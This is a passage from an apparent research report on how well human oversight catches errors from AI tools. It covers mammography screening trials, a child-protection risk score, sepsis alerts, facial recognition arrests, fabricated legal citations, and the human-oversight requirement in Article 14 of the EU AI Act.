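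Other countries vary the steps. In southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and readers refer only difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. In Britain, a third reader may settle a disagreement between the first two.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* covers 122,969 Norwegian screening examinations. Of every 1,000, 88 went to a consensus meeting because at least one reader had found them suspicious. The meeting dismissed nearly two thirds of these cases. The programme recalled the remaining 32 women and found cancer in about six.

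Studies of screening mainly use four measures:

- The *detection rate* is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.
- The *recall rate* is the share of women who come back for further tests. Most of them turn out not to have cancer, and these are the false positives.
- *Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a normal result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.
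- The *workload* is the number of times a radiologist reads a set of images.

Some of the additional cancers found when the detection rate rises may be harmless, especially *in situ* cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence that screening has caught important cancers.

### Older computer-aided detection

The closest example of a weak AI under strict human control is the computer-aided detection (CAD) software that American regulators approved in 1998. It marked suspicious spots on a mammogram but couldn't call patients back for more tests. The radiologist accepted or dismissed each mark.

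Regional registries recorded 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002, seven of which introduced CAD during that time. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) later compared 495,818 mammograms read by radiologists with CAD and 129,807 read without it. In the results below, sensitivity is the share of cancers that the radiologists caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who got a normal result.

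| | Seven facilities before CAD | Same facilities with CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The rise in sensitivity at the seven facilities could easily be due to chance, but the fall in specificity could not. Radiologists there also ordered a fifth more biopsies, while the number of cancers they found hardly changed. In the later data, CAD made no clear difference to sensitivity or specificity. But the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it concerns only a subgroup.

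One explanation for the lack of benefit is the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic view, CAD would catch one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to pick out the mark for that cancer from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A radiologist who dismisses thousands of false marks can easily dismiss the correct one too. In one large laboratory study they cite, the marks had no effect on radiologists' decisions.

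Another explanation is that CAD also influenced radiologists when it marked nothing. In a different laboratory study, radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible cancer if the software had left it unmarked. They seem to have relied on the missing mark when making their own judgment, and giving the radiologist the final word doesn't limit this kind of influence.

Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between facilities may account for part of the results. Inexperience with CAD is a less likely explanation, because leaving out each radiologist's first year of using it did not change the results. CAD still spread after American public insurance began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among patients with that insurance.

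### AI that decides who needs a second reader

The Swedish MASAI trial used a modern AI, Transpara, to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after reading the images without them.

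Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report how well the scores worked among the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| AI's score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

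The whole trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the screening results, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, add the interval cancers:

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
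| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With the AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Extra human work can't explain the gain, because they did less of it. This is the clearest evidence in the field that an AI can add to what the same people would achieve without it.

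The result for interval cancers is weaker. The rate was 12% lower with the AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that the AI procedure was no more than 20% worse.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Double reading might have found some of the other additional cancers at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier with AI. Others might never have caused harm. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring about this, because 53 of the additional 76 were invasive and both groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless.

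The MASAI protocol would not protect women from a bad AI, however. If the scores were random, more than nine in ten cancers would get only one reader. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so screening a group of this size with random scores would miss about 22 more cancers, assuming readers ignored the scores. But Lång and colleagues wanted readers to be slower to recall women with low scores and quicker to recall women with high ones. An AI that gave cancers low scores would therefore also make the single reader less suspicious of them.

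### AI as one of two readers

In the second-doctor procedure from the earlier examples, the AI has a narrower role as an independent reader. The closest real trial is ScreenTrustCAD, which Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues ran with 55,581 women at a Swedish hospital and reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023).

Two radiologists and an AI read every examination, and the radiologists didn't see the AI's result at first. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see the AI's findings. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2023), the three readers together flagged 6,002 women. After discussion, the radiologists recalled 1,716 of them, of whom 269 had cancer.

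Two radiologists and an AI read every examination, so Dembrower and colleagues could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and led to 4% fewer recalls. The increase was only about ten cancers, and the margin of error runs from no difference to 9% more. Still, having the AI do half of the initial readings did not make the process noticeably worse.

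A weakness of this design is that the radiologists knew a colleague was reading the same images, and the consensus discussion covered cases from all three readers. A radiologist working with only the AI might read differently, and the people who settle disagreements between the two might decide differently.

The AI also shifts work to the consensus meeting. In the Norwegian records, individual radiologists flagged 5.8% of examinations on average. If an AI set to flag the same share replaced one of the two readers, the share that went to consensus would rise from 8.8% to 10.4%. These figures imply that two radiologists both flag about 2.8% of examinations, while a radiologist and the AI both flag only about 1.2%. Since a radiologist and the AI flag the same women less often than two radiologists do, their errors probably overlap less too. That is useful, but the additional disagreements take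 time to resolve.

In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from two screening centres. Some needed arbitration only because an AI had replaced the second reader. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that the AI found more invasive cancers and reduced false positives, but that disagreements went to a third expert more often than when both readers were human.

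### AI as an additional reader

A programme can also keep both radiologists and use the AI only to look for cancers they missed. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng et al., 2023) describes such a system in three phases, from a single-centre pilot to full routine use. After ordinary double reading, the AI flagged some of the women whom the radiologists had not recalled, and a person reviewed those cases again. Hernström and colleagues report that a Hungarian study with this kind of protocol included 15,953 women.

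The AI's flags led to 70 to 110 additional readings per 1,000 women, depending on the phase, and raised the overall reading workload by 4% to 6%. The additional readings led to only 1.6 to 3 additional recalls per 1,000 women, so the reviewers dismissed at least 95% of the flags. The process found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women, and five in six of these were invasive.

Ng and colleagues needed about 45 to 160 additional readings, guided by the AI's flags, to find each additional cancer. As a rough comparison, ordinary double reading without an AI needs about 2,300, if the second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. A third radiologist reading everything would probably need even more, because two colleagues would already have found the easy cancers. Most of the AI's flags were wrong, but they were a far better guide than chance to where people should look again.

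GEMINI, a British study of 10,889 women, had a similar result. According to The ASCO Post's *AI integration in breast cancer screening increases detection rate*, reviewing the cases where the AI disagreed with routine double reading revealed 11 additional cancers.

### An alert after the radiologist has decided

In PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the AI had two roles. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the list of cases waiting for a reader. It also provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, the software then showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

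The study included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of the women. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without.

More than half of that improvement depends on the adjustment, because the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some could see its tags before they chose. They read the "normal" cases with the AI software and switched to their usual software for the difficult ones. This left fewer cancers in the AI group, so the adjustment was justified, but a randomised trial like MASAI wouldn't have needed such a large one.

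In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, and invasive ones from 4.8 to 5.2, though the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. In situ cancers, which are more likely to be harmless, therefore made up more than half of the increase.

The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a diagnosis, a much higher rate than for the old CAD marks. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be true of most, but the other reader would probably have caught some, because one radiologist's suspicion is enough for a consensus conference.

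The "normal" tag was meant to show radiologists which examinations needed less scrutiny. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where the software computed the same tags but didn't show them in the radiologists' usual viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The numbers of cancers are small and the groups were not random, but the lower rate in the AI group is what one would expect if the tag made radiologists overlook a few cancers.

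Finding those 20 cancers among the tagged examinations also required 1,905 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower. The human check on the "normal" tag therefore added little in this study, though it might have been the most important part of the process with a less accurate AI.

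### Learning when to defer

In all these protocols, a person reads every examination. CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, would let the AI decide some cases by itself. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that it learns which ones from records of past cases. Each record contains the AI's confidence that the patient has the disease, the doctor's opinion, and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. The images aren't needed. CoDoC uses these records to find the confidence levels at which the AI is more accurate than the doctor. For a new patient, it accepts the AI's answer at those levels, usually the very high and very low ones, and sends the other cases to a doctor.

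On a large British set of mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with common clinical procedures and missed no additional cancers. In other simulations, it left doctors with two thirds fewer cases to read.

In principle, this protocol works well with an unreliable AI. If the AI were worse than the doctor at every level of confidence, a system with enough data would learn to send every case to the doctor, and the AI would do no harm. The developers say that a few hundred past cases are typically enough, but 500 consecutive screening examinations would contain only about three cancers. A hospital would have to deliberately collect many more cancer cases to learn whether it is safe to rely on a confident "no" from the AI.

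All of CoDoC's results come from old records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the work as theoretical. The doctors in those records read easy and difficult cases together, and their accuracy might change if the system sent them only the difficult third. Nobody would check the cases the AI had decided, so its confident mistakes would stay hidden until a patient became ill. Such mistakes were common in the deferral experiment described earlier.

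### Correct warnings that people dismiss

A consensus panel that dismisses most of an AI's flags will probably dismiss some correct ones too. It is hard to tell how many, because a woman whose flag the panel dismisses doesn't get a biopsy, and if she has cancer, it becomes visible only later.

The German radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts. Eisemann and colleagues don't know whether the radiologists spared women unnecessary tests or missed a chance to find more cancers early. They plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

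In MASAI, the AI gave a special warning for about 1% of examinations, those with the highest risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall every woman with this warning unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, there were 490 such warnings. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. They dismissed the other 301 warnings, so they felt free to overrule the AI. If they had recalled every woman with a warning, total recalls would have risen by about a third.

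There is indirect evidence that radiologists miss some cancers by dismissing the AI's alarms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested old Norwegian mammograms with the version of Transpara used in MASAI. The AI gave its highest score, 10, to 45% of the examinations of women who later had an interval cancer, so it had in effect flagged nearly half of the cancers that screening had missed. In MASAI, where radiologists could see these scores, the rate of interval cancers was only 12% lower than with double reading.

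Much of that difference may be unavoidable. In the whole trial, 3,800 women had a score of 10, and recalling all of them would have more than tripled the number of recalls. A high score also helps little if neither radiologists nor further tests can yet find the cancer. But some of the dismissed warnings were probably correct and usable. Similarly, AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that ScreenTrustCAD's researchers worried that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when it was wrong and too rarely when it was right.

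### How reliable these AIs are alone

The modern trials are weaker evidence about unreliable AI than their size suggests, because most of the AI systems they tested are about as accurate as a single radiologist. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares an AI with the original screening radiologists on 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. The AI flagged 69% of the cancers and the radiologists flagged 64%. Both correctly cleared 96% of the women without cancer.

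Such an AI could still count as unreliable by the standard of a whole screening programme. If it wrongly flagged 4% of healthy women in ordinary screening, acting on every flag would produce more than twice as many false positives as in MASAI, where the rate was 1.5%. A single radiologist could also count as unreliable by this standard. The trials show that a good procedure can combine two readers of this quality, one of them an AI, and get better results than either would alone. They don't show what happens when the AI is much worse than the radiologists.

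One British screening site tested a weaker program as a third reader for nearly 10,000 mammograms, according to Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*. The AI flagged 1,135 cases that the radiologists had not. Only one of these led to a recall, and the woman did not have cancer. The AI also missed eight cancers that the radiologists had caught. The site's experts concluded that the AI was not accurate enough for the national screening programme.

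The AI caused the women no obvious harm, because it could only add cases for people to review and the radiologists' own findings still counted. But it also contributed nothing. GEMINI used a similar protocol on a similar number of British women and found 11 additional cancers.

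## Records of use in child protection, hospitals, policing and courts

In the screening trials, researchers set the rules and recorded what radiologists did. Many organisations that use AI also have written rules for checking its output, but outsiders rarely see whether staff follow them. Most of what we know comes from case records, audits, lawsuits and court decisions. These show how people behave when a mistake would hurt a real person, but they rarely include a comparison group, and lawsuits cover only failures that came to light.

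### Wrong risk scores at a child protection hotline

Call workers at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses county records on a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The records contain hundreds of entries on matters such as past contact with child welfare services and criminal history. The score reflects how likely the county is to later remove a child from the home or receive another report about the child.

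If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation. A worker can still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

For a time, some of the scores were wrong because faulty database queries returned zeros for information that was on file. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off.

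| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |
| Mandatory label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| Mandatory label | No label | 57% |

Workers were about twice as likely to investigate a case with a medium score if the score should have been higher. They seem to have chosen well, because more than half of these investigations led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15% for other cases with the same scores.

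Scores that were too high were harder to correct. Workers investigated 57% of the cases given the mandatory label by mistake, compared with about 45% of all cases. Some of these families would have been investigated anyway, because their correct scores may have been just below 18. We therefore can't tell how many investigations the label caused.

The approval rule may be part of the reason, since workers have to convince a supervisor only when they disagree with a high score. The rule protects children when the score is right but makes a wrong one harder to overrule. Even so, workers and supervisors dropped a third of the cases with the label.

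De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers could correct so many errors because they had heard the call and could open the original records, which still held the missing information. They had also learned to do the job without the tool, and it isn't clear that newer staff would do as well. The workers' errors overlapped little with the tool's because a failed query didn't change what the workers read. A mistake in the county's records would have misled both the tool and the worker.

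This is the strongest field evidence that people can make good decisions despite an AI's errors. But it doesn't support Ferrario and colleagues' suggestion that low reliability triggers scrutiny, because the workers apparently didn't know that the tool was faulty. They seem to have corrected its errors because they routinely looked at other evidence, not because they had learned to distrust it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. Most of the tool's scores were also right or nearly right, so it wasn't unreliable in general.

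After the tool arrived, workers investigated 71% of cases with a correct removal score of 18 or more, up from 58%, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. Yet workers investigated these cases about equally often whether the screen showed a high score or, by mistake, a much lower one. If the displayed score made no difference, it is hard to see how it caused the rise. Perhaps the tool made workers study the records more carefully in every case, or there were too few badly wrong scores for an effect to show.

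The county also learned the outcome only for families it investigated, so the data can't show how many children the workers wrongly left without help. And the decision to open a case is itself an official's judgement, which may be wrong.

### Sepsis alerts and alarm fatigue

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of American hospitals use an AI program from Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records, to repeatedly calculate each patient's risk of sepsis and alert staff when it is high. An alert doesn't start any treatment. A doctor or nurse still has to assess the patient, so the AI has little formal power.

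In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested the first version on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two county emergency departments, concluded that this version caught too few cases to be useful. This version cleared patients who didn't have sepsis about as well as random alerts would have.

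The second version is better at ranking patients by risk. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The program's AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was between 0.82 and 0.92. But it produced many alerts, and only a small share of them were right.

The share of correct alerts depends on how one counts them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of the patients whom the program flagged had sepsis. When the researchers counted every prediction separately, about 4% of the alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUC also fell, from 0.86 to 0.62. A hospital choosing software may look at the per-patient figure, but if every high score triggers an alert, the per-prediction figure is closer to what nurses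 experience.

A nurse who ignored every alert at that rate would be right 96% of the time. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking 25 alerts takes about two hours and finds one real case. Ignoring alerts can seem a reasonable use of limited time, even though one in 25 is real. The gradual loss of attention to alarms that are usually false is called *alarm fatigue*. Silencing repeated alerts, as the study of four health systems recommends, could reduce it.

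*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the program's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses had complained that there were too many. The hospital was under great pressure at the time, and the study notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. Still, the hospital responded to the complaints by removing the AI's influence rather than by checking its output more carefully.

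The Dutch chest X-ray program raised even more false flags for every true one, yet the procedure around it worked. The reviewer had time set aside and could dismiss most flags at a glance. A sepsis alert, by contrast, interrupts someone who is already busy and who can't tell from a glance at the screen whether it is right. Whether people check an unreliable AI or ignore it therefore depends on how much work checking takes as well as how often the AI is wrong.

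The sepsis studies mostly compare alerts with later diagnoses instead of recording how staff responded to each alert, so they provide stronger evidence that alerts burden staff than that ignoring them harms patients. The alerts may also have influenced the diagnoses. In the two emergency departments, the alerts were active throughout the study and may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and tests, which may have changed the scores. If an alert led to early treatment that prevented sepsis, it would count as a false alarm.

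### Face recognition as a lead

Police use face recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a large collection of photographs. The usual guidance is that a match is only a lead and that officers should find independent evidence before arresting anyone. This is the strictest protocol described so far, and under it even a very inaccurate program should do little harm.

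In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a false face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to his lawsuit, the department's own policy didn't allow a match to establish a suspect's identity, and the detective failed to verify it properly. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit. The judge held that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". This was an early ruling, and the court hasn't yet decided what the detective did.

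In another case, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives for $10 million. She alleges that police treated a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, reports in *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) that the police deny wrongdoing.

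CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. Some of them involve a longer chain of people. In a Nevada case described by Burt (2026) in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, police relied on a match from a private security system.

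A false match can be convincing because the software searches for people who look like the suspect. An officer or witness who compares the two photographs will therefore see a real resemblance. Neither person's comparison is independent evidence, because both rely on the same likeness that produced the match. Independent evidence has to come from something other than appearance, such as the alibi that cleared Osorio.

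Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a study in which London police using live face recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were. Green also reports that Detroit's police chief admitted the city's system was wrong 96% of the time.

That is the same error rate as for the sepsis alerts, but the danger here is that people accept the AI's output too readily. One possible reason is that a nurse sees many alerts and soon learns that most are false, while a detective may see only one match in a case and not learn that it was wrong until long after the arrest. A match also gives the detective a suspect, which the investigation lacked, while an alert only gives the nurse more work.

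A lead that is right once in 25 times could still be useful to police who check every lead. Police sometimes arrest people based on a match alone, but lawsuits can't show how often, because they don't include a count of the false matches officers discarded or the correct matches that led to convictions. Some wrongful arrests probably also never lead to a lawsuit, since a person without an alibi or a lawyer is less likely to prove the mistake.

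### Invented citations in court filings

Language models sometimes invent court cases that support the argument a user wants to make. Lawyers have a duty to check what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for submitting a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Some courts have since made this duty explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a change to one American state's court rules requiring verification that the authorities cited in a filing exist and that the citations are accurate.

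Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of violations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and stood at 117 partway through the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline and doesn't think the total is large. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

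These counts are not error rates. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. The number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown, though it must be large. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates had used AI at work. Hicks also points out that most cases in the database involve people who represented themselves, so the total is weaker evidence about lawyers than it seems.

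Still, fake cases ought to be among the easiest AI errors to catch. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a case exists, and lawyers have had ample warning since 2023. Yet some failed to check properly even after being caught. Masnick describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

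In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying the citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the corrected version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer still did not check the brief properly, despite knowing that the AI had made mistakes, having a duty to check and having just received a complaint.

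Courts have another safeguard, because the opposing side and the judge also read the filing. In many of the cases in the database, one of them found the problem. A court may therefore reach the right decision even if one side's brief is full of fabrications, although the other side has to pay for the checking. This safeguard works less well if the other side has no lawyer or relies on an AI that makes the same mistakes.

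Software can do some of the checking. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools that compare an AI's citations with court records. Similarly, the system for default judgments described earlier discarded quotes it couldn't find in the file. Such checks don't depend on how conscientious a lawyer is, but they catch only cases and quotes that don't exist. If the AI cites a real case for a point the case doesn't support, someone has to read the case to find the error.

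Fewer invented citations may not mean fewer legal errors. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green thinks failures like these are typical. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm. Others are meant to let officials use their own discretion and overrule the algorithm. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, though none of them defines it.

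Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people usually can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, and training doesn't eliminate automation bias. Judges regularly overrule algorithms, but often for the worse. In several American jurisdictions, they frequently detained defendants whom a risk score had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

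The second flaw is that the policies make faulty tools seem safe. An agency can adopt an algorithm it wouldn't trust alone by promising that a person will check it, and can then blame that person if something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief said the investigation had failed, not the software. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use or sell such a system.

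Green's other main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to prevent harm, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that may never change one is useless. The court had effectively approved the trivial case, in which an AI does no harm because it doesn't influence the sentence.

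Green thinks policymakers should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they trust it only when people often overrule it. This seems to contradict Ferrario and colleagues directly, but Green mostly discusses tools whose output people use as a premise for a decision rather than a prompt to look more closely. The evidence is therefore strong for risk scores in court and weaker for flags and second readers.

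As an alternative, Green proposes *institutional oversight*. Before an agency may use an algorithm for important decisions, it must justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public then has to review and approve the justification. Some uses, including face recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate the software is. For the rest, the rules depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision requires:

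| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

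Green would allow an unreliable AI, but only if the agency shows in advance that it helps. Ferrario and colleagues could accept this, since they ask for much the same evidence in their own checklist. They would probably disagree about the top right cell. Deciding whether to investigate a family requires a lot of discretion, so an untrustworthy risk score would be unacceptable, even if staff could correct its errors as well as the workers in Allegheny County did.

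Green mentions the Allegheny study but contrasts it with other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The two findings may be compatible, because whether people correct an AI depends on what else they know and what the rules allow. Oversight may also improve. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, describes an experiment in which more people recognised that an algorithm was biased if they received a simple explanation of it. Green accepts that some improvement is possible, for instance by asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's answer, but doubts that it will be enough.

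Another objection is that people can fail to correct many of an algorithm's errors and still decide no worse with it than without it. In Allegheny County, the share of investigations that led the county to open a new case rose from 18% to 21% after the tool was introduced, even though some of its scores were wrong. The rise could have other causes, but this is the kind of comparison that matters. Green's requirement that agencies show an improvement before they adopt a tool would produce more such evidence.

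### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI, such as systems for recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

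Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether the overseers catch errors. While the law was a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that the law should require tests of human oversight. Without such tests, a supplier could meet the oversight requirement with a warning and an override button even if nobody used the button correctly.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately checked and confirmed it. But police, border and asylum authorities are exempt if EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. The exemption could therefore cover arrests like those in the American lawsuits.

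Two checks are also less safe than they sound if both people look at the same photographs. Suppose each person would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9% of cases. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for overlapping errors gives

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.195

or almost 20%. Since a false match usually resembles the suspect, a high correlation is likely. Article 14 requires a second person but not a second kind of evidence, such as an alibi check.

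These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for biometric identification, to 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI that is part of a product with its own safety rules, such as a medical device, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

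The European Commission's research centre has tested whether overseers correct a biased AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken an arithmetic test or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well on the test or repaid more.

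About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Neither had much influence. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly better, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the AIs still changed the pattern of discrimination. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

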